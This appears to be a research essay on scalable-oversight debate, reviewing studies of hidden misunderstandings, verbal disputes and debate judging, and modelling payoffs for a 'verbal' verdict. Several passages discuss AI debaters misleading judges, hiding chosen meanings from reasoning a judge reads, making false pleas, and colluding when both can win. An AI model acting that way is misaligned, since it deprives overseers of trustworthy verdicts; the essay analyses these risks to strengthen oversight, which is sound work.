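A judge can ask both debaters the same clarifying question only after someone notices which word needs clarifying. AI models can help with this, but not reliably. In the most thorough study so far, the best general-purpose model found a little over half of the misunderstandings that researchers had planted in conversations, and about half of its questions revealed nothing new. It did much better when it could read each speaker's private thoughts.

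Other researchers have estimated what share of apparent errors, public disputes and conflicts between sources result from differing definitions. Their estimates range from almost none to about two-fifths, partly because the researchers counted different things.

### Agreeing to "learn Torch"

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical lead who tells an engineer to "go learn Torch" before debugging it. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, a modern toolkit for building AI models. The lead meant Lua-Torch, the older toolkit that their client still uses. Neither hesitates or contradicts the other, so anyone reading a transcript would see two people agreeing.

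This is a verbal agreement, and it is hard to detect by asking. If the two had known that they understood "Torch" differently, they would have talked about it. Since they didn't know, they would answer "no" if asked whether they disagreed about anything.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking more specific questions. An AI model reads the transcript and a short description of each participant's job, then writes a few multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed. For the lead and the engineer, a question might offer Lua-Torch and PyTorch as options. Each participant answers alone. If they choose different options, they probably understood the agreement differently. A simple program can compare their choices, so no model has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

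To measure how many misunderstandings a model misses, the researchers needed conversations in which they knew all or most of the misunderstandings. They had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, invent two participants with private goals and unstated assumptions, along with two to four misunderstandings between them, at least one of which was about the meaning of a shared term. GPT-5.4 then wrote a conversation that touched on every misunderstanding without either speaker explaining what they meant. The test set contains 300 of these conversations, on subjects from medicine to law.

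In one conversation, a product manager called Nina and a data scientist called Leo discuss software that looks for insider trading. They agree to reduce its "redundant output". Nina means separate alerts that give an analyst the same information, while Leo means repeated links in the network of people and companies that the software builds. They also agree to test the changes on "the last two weeks". Nina means the last two calendar weeks of processed data, and Leo means the latest complete fortnight of transactions.

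### Finding the planted misunderstandings

Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, answered the questions once as each participant, using that participant's private goals, assumptions and thoughts. GPT-5.4 then applied what Liu and colleagues call a validity filter to every question on which the answers differed. A question passed if the difference reflected a real gap in understanding rather than just loose wording, the participants hadn't openly debated the point, and no earlier question had exposed the same gap.

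The researchers scored each model on precision and recall. Precision, $P$, is the share of its questions that exposed a planted misunderstanding, leaving out any that passed the filter but exposed something the researchers hadn't planted. Recall, $R$, is the share of the planted misunderstandings that its questions exposed. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is high only if both are high. The table gives the average F1 for GPT-5.4 and for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

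| What the model did | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript and listed hidden disagreements | 32.2% | 22.3% |
| Read the transcript and wrote questions | 49.5% | 28.0% |
| Wrote questions after also reading the speakers' private thoughts | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| Wrote questions after also reading their private goals and assumptions | 82.0% | 75.8% |
| Wrote questions after reading all of these | 84.4% | 76.4% |

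All nine models in the study did better at writing questions than at listing disagreements, by an average of 13.5 points. Writing a question is easier in one way, because the model only has to guess where two people *might* differ, and their answers then show whether they do.

The private material made a larger difference. With all of it, the small model easily beat GPT-5.4 with the transcript alone. This isn't surprising, since the private assumptions come close to stating the planted misunderstandings. But it suggests that the models mostly lacked information, and that better reasoning about the same transcript would help less. GPT-5.4 still scored 21.5 points more than Qwen3-8B on the same transcripts, so Liu and colleagues' doubt that general improvements in reasoning will solve the problem seems too strong. Newer models than the nine in the study may well do better.

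A model can also ask a good question without knowing what anyone is thinking. In another conversation, two colleagues agree to promote an "attention model". One means an older kind of neural network with an attention mechanism added, and the other means something like a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transcript doesn't show who means which, but a model that knew both uses could have asked which one each colleague meant.

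A model trying to raise its recall would need to ask about many phrases that turned out to be harmless. F1 penalises this, which is reasonable because busy people have to answer the questions. A judge who questions copies of two AI debaters has less reason to limit the number of questions. The copies can answer a hundred questions with little compute, and a program can show the judge only those they answer differently. For this purpose, GPT-5.4's recall of 57.7% is more informative than its F1, and it could probably increase its recall by asking more questions.

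Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B for the task. They first had it imitate useful questions that GPT-5.4 had written for 300 conversations, then used reinforcement learning with F1 as the reward. The trained model, IoA-Prober-8B, reached 51.8%, up from 28.0% before training. Its small lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

The scores depend on the AI model that applies the filter, and its verdicts aren't always consistent. For Nina and Leo's conversation, IoA-Prober-8B wrote five questions and exposed all four planted misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 wrote twelve and scored zero, although three of its questions exposed real differences that nobody had planted. Three more exposed planted misunderstandings, but the filter rejected them because the transcript had already revealed those misunderstandings. Yet the filter had given IoA-Prober-8B full credit for two of the same misunderstandings,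 including the one about "redundant output". The zero is therefore a poor measure of how useful GPT-5.4's questions would have been to Nina and Leo.

### Real meetings and teams of AI agents

The researchers then tried the method on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants, mostly about research and software. IoA-Prober-8B, GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen3-8B each wrote a set of questions. The participants answered them without knowing which model wrote each set. They then saw where their answers differed and said whether each difference was a genuine disagreement that the meeting hadn't resolved.

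IoA-Prober-8B found 2.89 hidden disagreements per meeting when one participant's confirmation was enough, but only 1.22 when everyone in the meeting had to confirm that the disagreement was genuine. GPT-5.4 found 1.89 and 0.61. Liu and colleagues prefer the lenient count because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise the misunderstanding. However, asking about a difference can make it look more important than it was. Even on the strict count, participants left a typical meeting with about one misunderstanding that none of them had noticed.

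Not all of these were about words. The researchers sorted the planted misunderstandings, and the 116 that participants in the real meetings confirmed, by what the parties differed over:

| Type | What the parties differ over | Share of planted | Share in real meetings | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term means | 24.2% | 18.1% | 61.5% | 49.1% |
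| Referential | Which particular thing they are talking about | 15.8% | 2.6% | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| Criterial | What standard a shared goal has to meet | 23.3% | 31.9% | 67.1% | 65.4% |
| Scopal | What a task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Presuppositional | What is already known or decided | 4.8% | 7.8% | 51.7% | 56.9% |
| Procedural | How to carry out an agreed plan | 13.3% | 20.7% | 58.8% | 58.1% |

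The last two columns give recall on the planted misunderstandings. GPT-5.4 was better than the trained model at finding definitional ones, even though its overall score was slightly lower.

The definitional share probably understates how often meaning was the problem. Two colleagues may agree that a model brings "clear economic gains" when one means profits in a simulation and the other means profits that remain after the costs of real trading. This looks like a difference over a standard, and on Chalmers's account they also disagree about what the phrase means. If all the criterial and scopal cases were like this, about two-thirds of the misunderstandings in both sets would concern the meaning of some phrase. The true figure is presumably between a fifth and two-thirds.

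A model can't find most differences in word use just by looking for ambiguous words. When a program chose the four phrases whose words have the most dictionary senses and GPT-5.4 wrote questions about them, GPT-5.4's F1 fell to 2.2%. It reached 9.7% when it chose the four most ambiguous phrases itself. It often chose sensible phrases but offered generic meanings as the options, so both participants picked the same one. For example, a judge might ask William James's campers whether "go round" means "circle" or "visit". They would all answer "circle", and the judge would wrongly conclude that they meant the same thing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote better options and reached 39.9% when it chose the four most ambiguous phrases, not far below its 43.0% without that restriction.

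Liu and colleagues also used the questions to help AI agents work together. In one test, two copies of Qwen3-8B discussed each of 148 programming tasks before one of them wrote the program. In 39.9% of the tasks, the copies then gave different answers to at least one of IoA-Prober-8B's questions. Some of these differences were probably random variation, but the result is evidence that two copies of a model can finish a discussion with different ideas of what they agreed on. After the copies discussed the differences, they solved 25.0% of the tasks instead of 21.6%, or about five more.

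The gain was larger on HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems in which each agent has some information that the others lack. Success rose from 24.6% to 35.4%, but only to 26.2% when the agents had to search for hidden disagreements on their own, even though they talked for far longer. This supports asking specific questions. A judge who just asks two debaters whether they mean the same thing will probably learn very little.

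### Errors that may be differences in meaning

An AI model can also seem to have a fact wrong when it only understands a word differently. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (Allen and Groth, 2025) was an early attempt to measure how often this happens. Metalinguistic disagreements are about the meaning or use of words.

Allen and Groth took 250 statements from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as links between two things, such as "chocolate – made from material – sugar". Nine AI models each read a related Wikipedia summary, judged whether the statement was true and explained why. Allen and Groth treated Wikidata as correct, so a model that called a statement false had apparently made an error. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then read every explanation and flagged those that showed a disagreement about meaning.

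The models rejected 24.6% of the statements on average, and GPT-4o flagged 9.7%. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it rejected 26 statements and received 10 flags. Together, the nine models made 554 rejections and received 219 flags. If the flags are right and all of them belong to rejected statements, about two-fifths of the rejections were disagreements over meaning rather than errors. The share would be lower if some flags belong to accepted statements, since GPT-4o read the explanations for those too.

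Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, rejected the statement about chocolate. Its explanation was that chocolate is made from cacao seeds and that people add sugar to sweeten it. If we ban "made from", no disagreement between Haiku and Wikidata remains here, so the flag seems correct.

The second published example is less convincing. Haiku denied that James II of England was "followed by" Mary II, because she had *replaced* him after he was deposed. Its history was roughly right, and banning "followed by" would again leave nothing to dispute. But few people use "followed by" in a way that excludes replacement, so Haiku's explanation may just have been muddled, and an AI judge could easily mistake a muddled explanation for an unusual definition. The results for the weakest model, Mistral 7B, suggest that this happens. It rejected 126 statements and received 66 flags, a higher proportion than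 any other model, but it is unlikely to have used words in the most unusual ways.

The first limitation Allen and Groth list is that nobody had checked the flags against human judgement. They propose a benchmark of disagreements that people have labelled as factual or metalinguistic, with some clear cases of neither to catch false alarms. The study also used models from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform.

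The distinction still matters in practice. Allen and Groth point out that a developer can correct a factual error by supplying the right fact, but may need to add a definition to the prompt or redesign the knowledge graph if the model understood a term differently. Debate training has no built-in way to choose between these fixes. It would mark Haiku's answer wrong, which might teach Haiku to call sugar a material of chocolate without teaching it any new facts about chocolate.

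### How often do disputes turn on definitions?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a large analysis of public arguments about AI, found few verbal disputes. It used three AI models to study what guests said about the risks of AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where their premises conflicted.

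In arguments about whether AI threatens human survival, only about 4% of the root disagreements (those that don't depend on another disagreement) were over definitions, while about two-thirds were over causal claims and forecasts. In arguments about employment, almost none were over definitions. Definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of these arguments to rule out chance.

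These shares may be too low because of the method. Before comparing any premises, the AI models discarded every pair of conclusions that one person could consistently hold, and the conclusions in a merely verbal dispute, correctly understood, are such a pair. The models discarded 18% of the pairs about human survival and 74% of those about AI companions. Koçak and colleagues take the 74% as a sign that the two sides were often making claims about different things. Definitions are also easy to miss because speakers tend not to state them. The models had to infer 39.7% of the definitional premises, compared with 9.1% of the factual ones.

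It can also be hard to tell a disagreement over a definition from one over values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he was concerned about AI in human relationships because he thinks real human interaction is preferable. The analysis classed all their disagreements as evaluative, although the two might seem to differ only over the meaning of "connection". The method of elimination supports this classification, because without using that word they can still disagree about whether a person is better off with an AI companion or a human friend. Two human reviewers approved 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the extraction, not the classification of disagreements.

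In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions to which reliable written sources give different answers. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, sorted the conflicts by cause and put about 42% of the questions in a class for differences of scope or definition. This share is higher than for podcasts partly because the class is broader than Koçak and colleagues' category of definitions. But web pages also tend to give a date or a number without explaining what it measures, while podcast guests have hours to explain themselves.

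For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. She was born on the 26th but regarded the 27th, the day of her baptism, as her true birthday. Of the 32 AI models in the study, 18 gave both dates from memory, and 13 gave only one. On questions classed as conflicts of scope or definition, the models recalled both answers 30.5% of the time on average. If two debaters cited different dates, a judge model that recalled only one of them would probably conclude that somebody was lying, when it should check what each source meant by "birthday".

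This test measures what the models remember, and a model could remember both dates without understanding why they differ. A model could also work out the reason during a debate from sources the debaters quote.

A developer can remove some conflicts between sources by rewriting the question. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of research on conflicting information, separates conflicts caused by ambiguous questions from those caused by contradictory evidence. For a question about George Washington's occupation, one source may describe the American president and another a jazz trombonist of the same name, and specifying which man is meant would resolve the conflict. But the survey also cites a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions, and rewording the question can't resolve those conflicts.

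### From colleagues to debaters

The participants in Liu and colleagues' study had good reason to answer honestly because they wanted their projects to succeed. Debaters usually have different instructions. The prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recommends "persuasive rhetoric" and makes winning each debater's primary objective. A debater with these instructions would choose whichever option helped its case. A judge could reduce this problem by questioning earlier copies of the debaters, as in cross-examination.

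The judge, or a model with no stake in the result, should also be the one to write the questions. Liu and colleagues warn against questions designed to create a disagreement where there was none. A losing debater would have a motive to write such questions, since the judge might then dismiss the whole dispute as verbal.

Another difference is that the study concerns disagreements that nobody had noticed, and its filter rejects any point that the participants had openly debated. In a debate, the main disagreement is explicit, but it may not be obvious that it concerns the meaning of a word. So the results apply most directly to the claims that both debaters *accept*, where a judge has as few clues as somebody reading the conversation about Torch. The disputed claim should be easier, since the judge already knows which sentence to ask about.

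Debaters may have less unshared context than colleagues do. The lead and the engineer misunderstood each other because they had different experience, but two debaters often start with the same question and documents. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), groups of two or three AI models discussed 50 survey questions and changed their chosen answers in only about 5% of turns. The paper suggests that when all the models answer from the same prompt, one rarely lacks context that another has, and that such gaps are more likely when agents use different tools or work in different environments. If two debaters share everything except their assigned sides, the context each lacks is mainly how the other has interpreted the question.

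Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text might reveal that a debater chose a meaning to suit its side. It might write, for example, that it will take "backward compatible" to cover only source code because that makes its side easier to defend. In Liu and colleagues' study, the speakers' private thoughts alone raised GPT-5.4's score from 49.5% to 74.1%. However, the researchers had told the model that wrote those thoughts to include what each speaker meant. Real reasoning is often less explicit, and a debater that expects the judge to read it has a reason to leave such things out. A model might also settle on a meaning without writing anything about it. A judge should therefore treat a stated choice of meaning as a useful clue, but conclude nothing from its absence.

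Requiring debaters to respond to each other more fully may not help either. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that AI agents in a discussion can adopt one another's answers without adopting the reasoning behind them. It describes one remedy in which every agent must state whether it agrees with each of the others' claims, and why. The agents then use more of the same vocabulary in their explanations, which makes their reasoning easier to compare. But two agents can use the same word and still mean different things by it, as the lead and the engineer did with "Torch".

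### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether debate can distinguish verbal disputes from substantive ones. Such a test would need disputes already labelled verbal or substantive, and a judge who hears AI debaters argue about them. Three searches of a large archive of research preprints found no such study, though they would have missed one published only on a blog or forum.

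The closest work is a system by Giovannelli and Kent in which models attack one another's definitions. The definitions are meant to prevent agreement or disagreement that is "purely terminological". An argument in this system can be no stronger than its definitions, so opponents have a strong incentive to examine them, which they lack in ordinary debate. But opponents gain by attacking any important definition, even one that both sides understand in the same way, so frequent attacks wouldn't show that the system detects verbal disputes.

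Researchers could build a direct test by planting the differences in advance, as Liu and colleagues did. For a question about a software update, they could give two debaters the same facts but different senses of "backward compatible". In a second version, the debaters would use the term in the same sense but have conflicting reports of what the software does, and in a third they would differ in both ways. The judge would choose a winner and label each dispute as verbal, substantive or partly verbal. The researchers could then compare ordinary debate with debates in which the judge bans a word or questions copies of both debaters.

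People would need to check the labels, since Allen and Groth's results show that an unchecked AI judge can settle little. The researchers should also count separately how often a judge mistakes a verbal dispute for a substantive one and how often it does the reverse. The first mistake rewards one debater for its choice of words. The second may let a false claim about the software go unchallenged, which could do more harm if somebody then installs the update.

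## What should a judge do when both debaters are right in their own sense?

A judge who finds that both debaters are right in their own sense should be able to return a third verdict, "verbal", instead of picking a winner. The usual debate rules don't include this verdict. If it were added, a losing debater could escape defeat by falsely claiming that the two sides mean different things. The judge therefore has to check any such claim, and the developer has to make sure that debaters don't gain by making it falsely.

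### Rules that require a winner

Irving and colleagues ask the judge to pick a winner even when both debaters have told the truth. They add that the judge can punish a debater for misleading behaviour the opponent exposes, even if the result doesn't answer the original question. This would help against a debater who hid the second sense of "go round", but neither side in the squirrel debate needs to mislead anyone.

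The 2019 rules make the judge's job harder because the judge must assume that at least one debater is honest and look for evidence of a lie. A judge who finds none may punish whichever debater phrased something badly. Barnes and colleagues argued that the judge's decision doesn't really matter when both debaters lie, because it doesn't change which strategy is best. That argument doesn't apply when both debaters are honest, because the judge's choice between them determines which use of the word the training rewards.

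At the end of a debate under these rules, the judge compares a claim with the same claim plus an objection, and decides which is more accurate and helpful. Suppose the claim is that the man goes round the squirrel, and the objection is that he never passes behind it. The two together are more informative than the claim alone, so the objector should probably win. If the claim is instead that he doesn't go round it, and the objection is that he passes to its north, east, south and west, the objector should probably win again, so the verdict would depend on which debater was objecting.

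Some of the same researchers later proposed asking judges which answer is better, instead of which is true. The judge then doesn't have to decide, for example, whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king. If the debaters can write their own answers, this change also favours a debater who opens with James's distinction. If they can only answer yes or no, the judge has to guess which sense would be more useful to whoever asked.

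The closest precedent for a third verdict is the reward that Irving and colleagues propose for a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. In their vacation example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob could rebut this by finding an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Similarly, a debater could argue that a dispute is verbal by naming two senses of the disputed word and saying what is true in each. The opponent could rebut this by stating, without the word, a relevant claim that the first debater rejects. That would be impossible in the squirrel debate but easy in a dispute over whether a software function returns 7 or 8.

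Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if a debater can successfully plead ignorance on any question. They also point out that a developer will notice if debaters plead ignorance too often, because few debates will produce answers, but nothing in the results will show that they plead it too rarely. Both points also apply when a debater pleads that the dispute is verbal.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who questions a single AI system about a claim, then accepts or rejects it. The model excludes statements without a definite truth value, and a person who runs out of rounds has to reject the claim. Clarifying questions can guide later checks but don't count as evidence. If a person used this procedure on the squirrel anyway, they might reject "he goes round it" and, in a separate review, also reject "he doesn't go round it". This is cautious, but the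 person wouldn't learn that an ambiguous phrase caused both rejections.

### What accuracy leaves out

Researchers usually measure a debate protocol by how often the judge picks the right answer. The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used handwritten digits. Two AI players saw the digit, but the judge, a small image classifier, did not. Each player named a digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six. Given six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates where the dishonest player had to commit to a digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. Without that rule, the rate was 74.4%.

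Results with text are mixed. In two 2024 studies summarised by Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when a weak judge could see everything. Buhl and colleagues likewise say that most exceptions to debate's success came from experiments with fewer rounds or less hidden information. Debate seems to help most reliably when it shows the judge something new, but in the squirrel debate the judge soon has nothing new to learn about the movements.

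We can learn little about verbal disputes from these results, because researchers need an answer key to calculate accuracy. If a question has two defensible answers, they can remove it, as the 2019 team tried to do, or leave it in and mark one answer correct. If they leave it in, a judge who recognises the ambiguity may score worse than one who doesn't. Suppose a test has 90 clear questions and 10 whose answers depend on what a word means, and two judges both get all the clear ones right. The first tosses a coin on the other ten and scores 95% on average. The second correctly says that all ten disputes are verbal, but scores 90% because the answer key doesn't include that option.

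Answer keys can also reflect a wrong reading of the question. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and the transcripts exposed tasks whose written description didn't match the tests. A program for such a task could follow the description, and so be correct in one sense, but fail the tests, and so be incorrect in another. The researchers audited these mismatches and revised the benchmark. The debates were useful here because people read the transcripts, since a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" would not have revealed the mismatch.

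### What the safety case assumes

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and in their safety case they try to put an upper limit on the share of wrong answers. If a question is ambiguous, this share isn't well defined until somebody chooses a sense. They leave out value judgements, but ambiguous questions about facts remain.

Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that could not be run in practice, in which the debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and simulated human judges assess every line of the debate. They assume that this process would mostly give true answers, and argue that a real debate would approximate it. In the squirrel example, the judges would read many arguments for both answers and still have to choose what "go round" means.

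One objection Buhl and colleagues consider is that judges who see only the last step of each line of argument might not notice a debater equivocating. Cross-examination avoids this problem, but prover-estimator debate, which the safety case uses, does not. They hope that a future protocol can combine the two. Such a protocol would catch a debater who switches between senses of a term, but not two debaters who each use the term consistently in a different sense.

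Prover-estimator debate returns no answer when an argument isn't stable, which Buhl and colleagues regard as safe, though not useful. A developer could handle ambiguous questions the same way, but would need a separate test to detect them, because in cases like the squirrel example, the answer in each sense is stable.

The safety case also includes a strict check on research papers written by the AI system. A version of the model holds several debates on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of them. Suppose a paper includes the claim that a new training method is "more robust", which is true in one sense and false in another, and each judge picks a sense at random. The paper would pass ten debates about once in a thousand attempts. Even if nine out of ten judges used the favourable sense, it would pass only 35%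 of the time. Rejecting a good paper does little harm by itself, but with a verdict of "verbal" the developers would know that they only need to define a word.

### Letting the debaters concede

Debaters who want to find the right answer have less reason to hide an ambiguity. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a protocol in which two AI models, called consultants, try to agree or isolate the crux of their disagreement instead of trying to win. Each consultant first answers a question independently. Then, for up to five turns, it reads the other's latest argument, lists every point on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger case on each point or calls it a tie. It may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion stops when the answers match, and a weaker model acts as judge.

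The test used 620 disagreements over difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and other graduate-level subjects. In each disagreement, exactly one of the two consultants started with the right answer. The consultants were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. For comparison, the judges also answered alone, read a debate in which neither side could change its answer, or read five rounds of argument from each consultant working independently.

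| How the answer was chosen | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent sets of arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the more accurate consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set. It also won in 11 of 12 when the researchers selected questions so that each consultant was right about half the time. Debate did badly in this test, where tossing a coin between the two answers would have scored 50%. But disagreement resolution was no better overall than always taking the more accurate consultant's first answer, although a judge wouldn't normally know which consultant that was.

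Most of the credit belongs to the consultants, because the judge did very little. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini then adopted their answer in 363 of 365 cases for one pair and all 242 for the other. Jiang and colleagues show that when the consultants nearly always agree, the judge's accuracy is roughly

$$P(\text{both right}) + q \cdot P(\text{still disagree}),$$

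where $q$ is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two different answers. If the second probability is close to zero, a better judge hardly improves the result.

Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both consultants settle on a wrong answer. On the hardest question set, judges were about 38% accurate after GPT-4o and Claude had tried to resolve their disagreements, compared with about 57% after reading the two models' independent arguments. The consultants usually reported high confidence even when they kept a wrong answer or switched to one. Stronger judges also did slightly better with debate than with disagreement resolution, presumably because they could learn something from the conflict.

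The protocol almost lets the consultants say that they mean different things. They are prompted to look for conceptual disagreements and unstated assumptions, and they can tie on any point, but they must still choose one of the listed answers. The judge may say that neither consultant won, but must then choose an answer too. Even if the two sides of the squirrel debate discovered James's distinction, one would have to adopt the other's answer or they would have to keep disagreeing.

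Allowing "verbal" as a joint answer would fix this, but a judge who accepts 605 out of 607 agreements would probably also accept that answer without checking it. If the dispute was in fact factual, nobody would then look for the fact. The protocol also stops as soon as the answers match, so two consultants could settle on "yes" while understanding the question differently.

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how easily a debater could falsely claim that both sides are right in their own sense. The task is to give "the correct intermediate result" when combining 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, to make 24. Claude answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, because 3 + 3 = 6, but the only way it found to make 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. In the debate, the side defending 6 admitted that the other solution was valid but complained that it involved fractions.

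That debater could have argued that "intermediate result" has two senses, either any number that comes up along the way or a number that a solution needs. A judge might well have believed this. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer after reading independent arguments from the two consultants, but added that the validity of intermediate results was "debatable". Banning the phrase shows that this defense would be false. The debaters would still disagree about whether adding the two threes first can lead to 24. It can't, because no combination of 6, 7 and 7 makes 24.

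### Checking what a critic says

Such a claim helps only if the judge tests it. Elasky and colleagues studied how judges treat a critic's claims in a protocol called proposer-critic debate. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same protocol without the critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

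The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the solution itself instead of only summarising the arguments.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
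|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, although the gain in the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the judge checked less with a critic present and treated the critic's claims as testimony. Those critics were also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Because the two problems occurred together, five pairings can't show which mattered more.

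If one debater says the two mean different things by a word, a judge might only consider whether that sounds reasonable. The judge could instead test it by banning the word, asking the opponent for a claim that the first debater rejects, or putting the same clarifying question to earlier copies of both debaters. These checks are less decisive than running a program. Elasky and colleagues didn't test tasks where correctness is hard to verify, so a judge that checks code carefully might still be careless about meaning.

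The results also suggest when to let a debater claim that both sides are right in their own sense. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the verdicts. A developer could therefore let the critic open by saying that the answer is right in one sense and wrong in another, as a third option besides agreeing or disagreeing. The critic would have to state both senses then, before seeing the proposer's reply.

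Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and a judge before relying on them. To test a third verdict, that both debaters are right in their own sense, the developer could show the judge a mix of true and false pleas for it and record how often the judge accepts each kind. Those two rates determine whether any system of rewards can make the verdict work.

### Paying for a true plea

Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1. A debater may also plead that the dispute is verbal, which pays $b$ if the judge accepts the plea and $-c$ if the judge rejects it. Let $t$ be the judge's chance of accepting a true plea and $f$ the chance of accepting a false one. The expected payments are

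$$\text{true plea: } tb-(1-t)c, \qquad \text{false plea: } fb-(1-f)c.$$

The developer wants two things. In a verbal dispute where each side is equally likely to win, a debater expects 0 from carrying on, so a true plea should pay more than 0. In a factual dispute, a debater with an 80% chance of losing expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a false plea should pay less than that. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true pleas and 50% of false ones. With $b = 0.2$ and $c = 1.5$, the payments are

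$$0.9(0.2)-0.1(1.5)=0.03, \qquad 0.5(0.2)-0.5(1.5)=-0.65.$$

Both conditions hold, but by small margins. With the same payments, a true plea stops being worthwhile in an even contest if the judge accepts fewer than about 88% of true pleas. A false plea becomes attractive to the losing debater if the judge accepts more than about 53% of false pleas. These acceptance rates are invented, and 90% may be optimistic, since GPT-5.4's questions found only 57.7% of the misunderstandings planted in ordinary conversations.

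A debater who is certain to lose would still cheat, because a false plea has an expected score of −0.65 and losing scores −1. Raising the stakes to $b = 0.3$ and $c = 2.4$ solves this. The expected score is still 0.03 for a true plea, but it falls to −1.05 for a false one, which is worse than losing.

The penalty $c$ for a false plea has to be larger than an ordinary loss. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge could give graded scores between −1 and 1 instead of a simple win or loss. If $c$ can't exceed 1 and the judge accepts half of all false pleas, a debater who pleads falsely loses at most 0.5 points on average, which is better than the −0.6 that the losing debater expects. To keep the penalty within that range, the developer would need a judge who accepts fewer than about 36% of false pleas while still accepting 90% of true ones.

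No payments work if the judge accepts true and false pleas equally often ($t = f$), because both kinds of plea then have the same expected payment, which can't be both above 0 and below −0.6. Any difference between the rates is enough in principle, but a small one requires large payments. If the judge accepts 60% of true pleas and 50% of false ones, $b$ must exceed 2.4. An accepted plea would then pay over twice as much as a win, and a debater would gain more from learning to make pleas sound convincing than from learning to answer questions.

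Only one debater needs an incentive to make the plea. If the judge has an 80% chance of preferring the compass sense of "go round", the debater who uses that sense expects 0.6 from continuing to argue and won't make the plea. The opponent expects −0.6 from continuing and does much better with a true plea, which scores 0.03. The plea will therefore usually come from the debater whose sense the judge is less likely to share, and the judge shouldn't dismiss it just because that debater was losing.

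The developer also has to decide what the other debater receives. Giving both debaters $b$ would reward them for agreeing that every dispute is verbal, even though it seems fair when both were right. If the judge accepted joint pleas as readily as GPT-4o-mini accepted agreements, each debater could expect about 0.19 per debate without answering anything, compared with 0 from an even contest. Irving and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping debate zero-sum, which is that debaters who can both win might collude. In a zero-sum version, the opponent would lose $b$ when the judge accepted a plea and gain $c$ when the judge rejected it. The opponent would then have a motive to deny even a true plea, so the judge should ignore a bare denial and ask for a claim that the debaters still dispute when it is stated without the disputed word.

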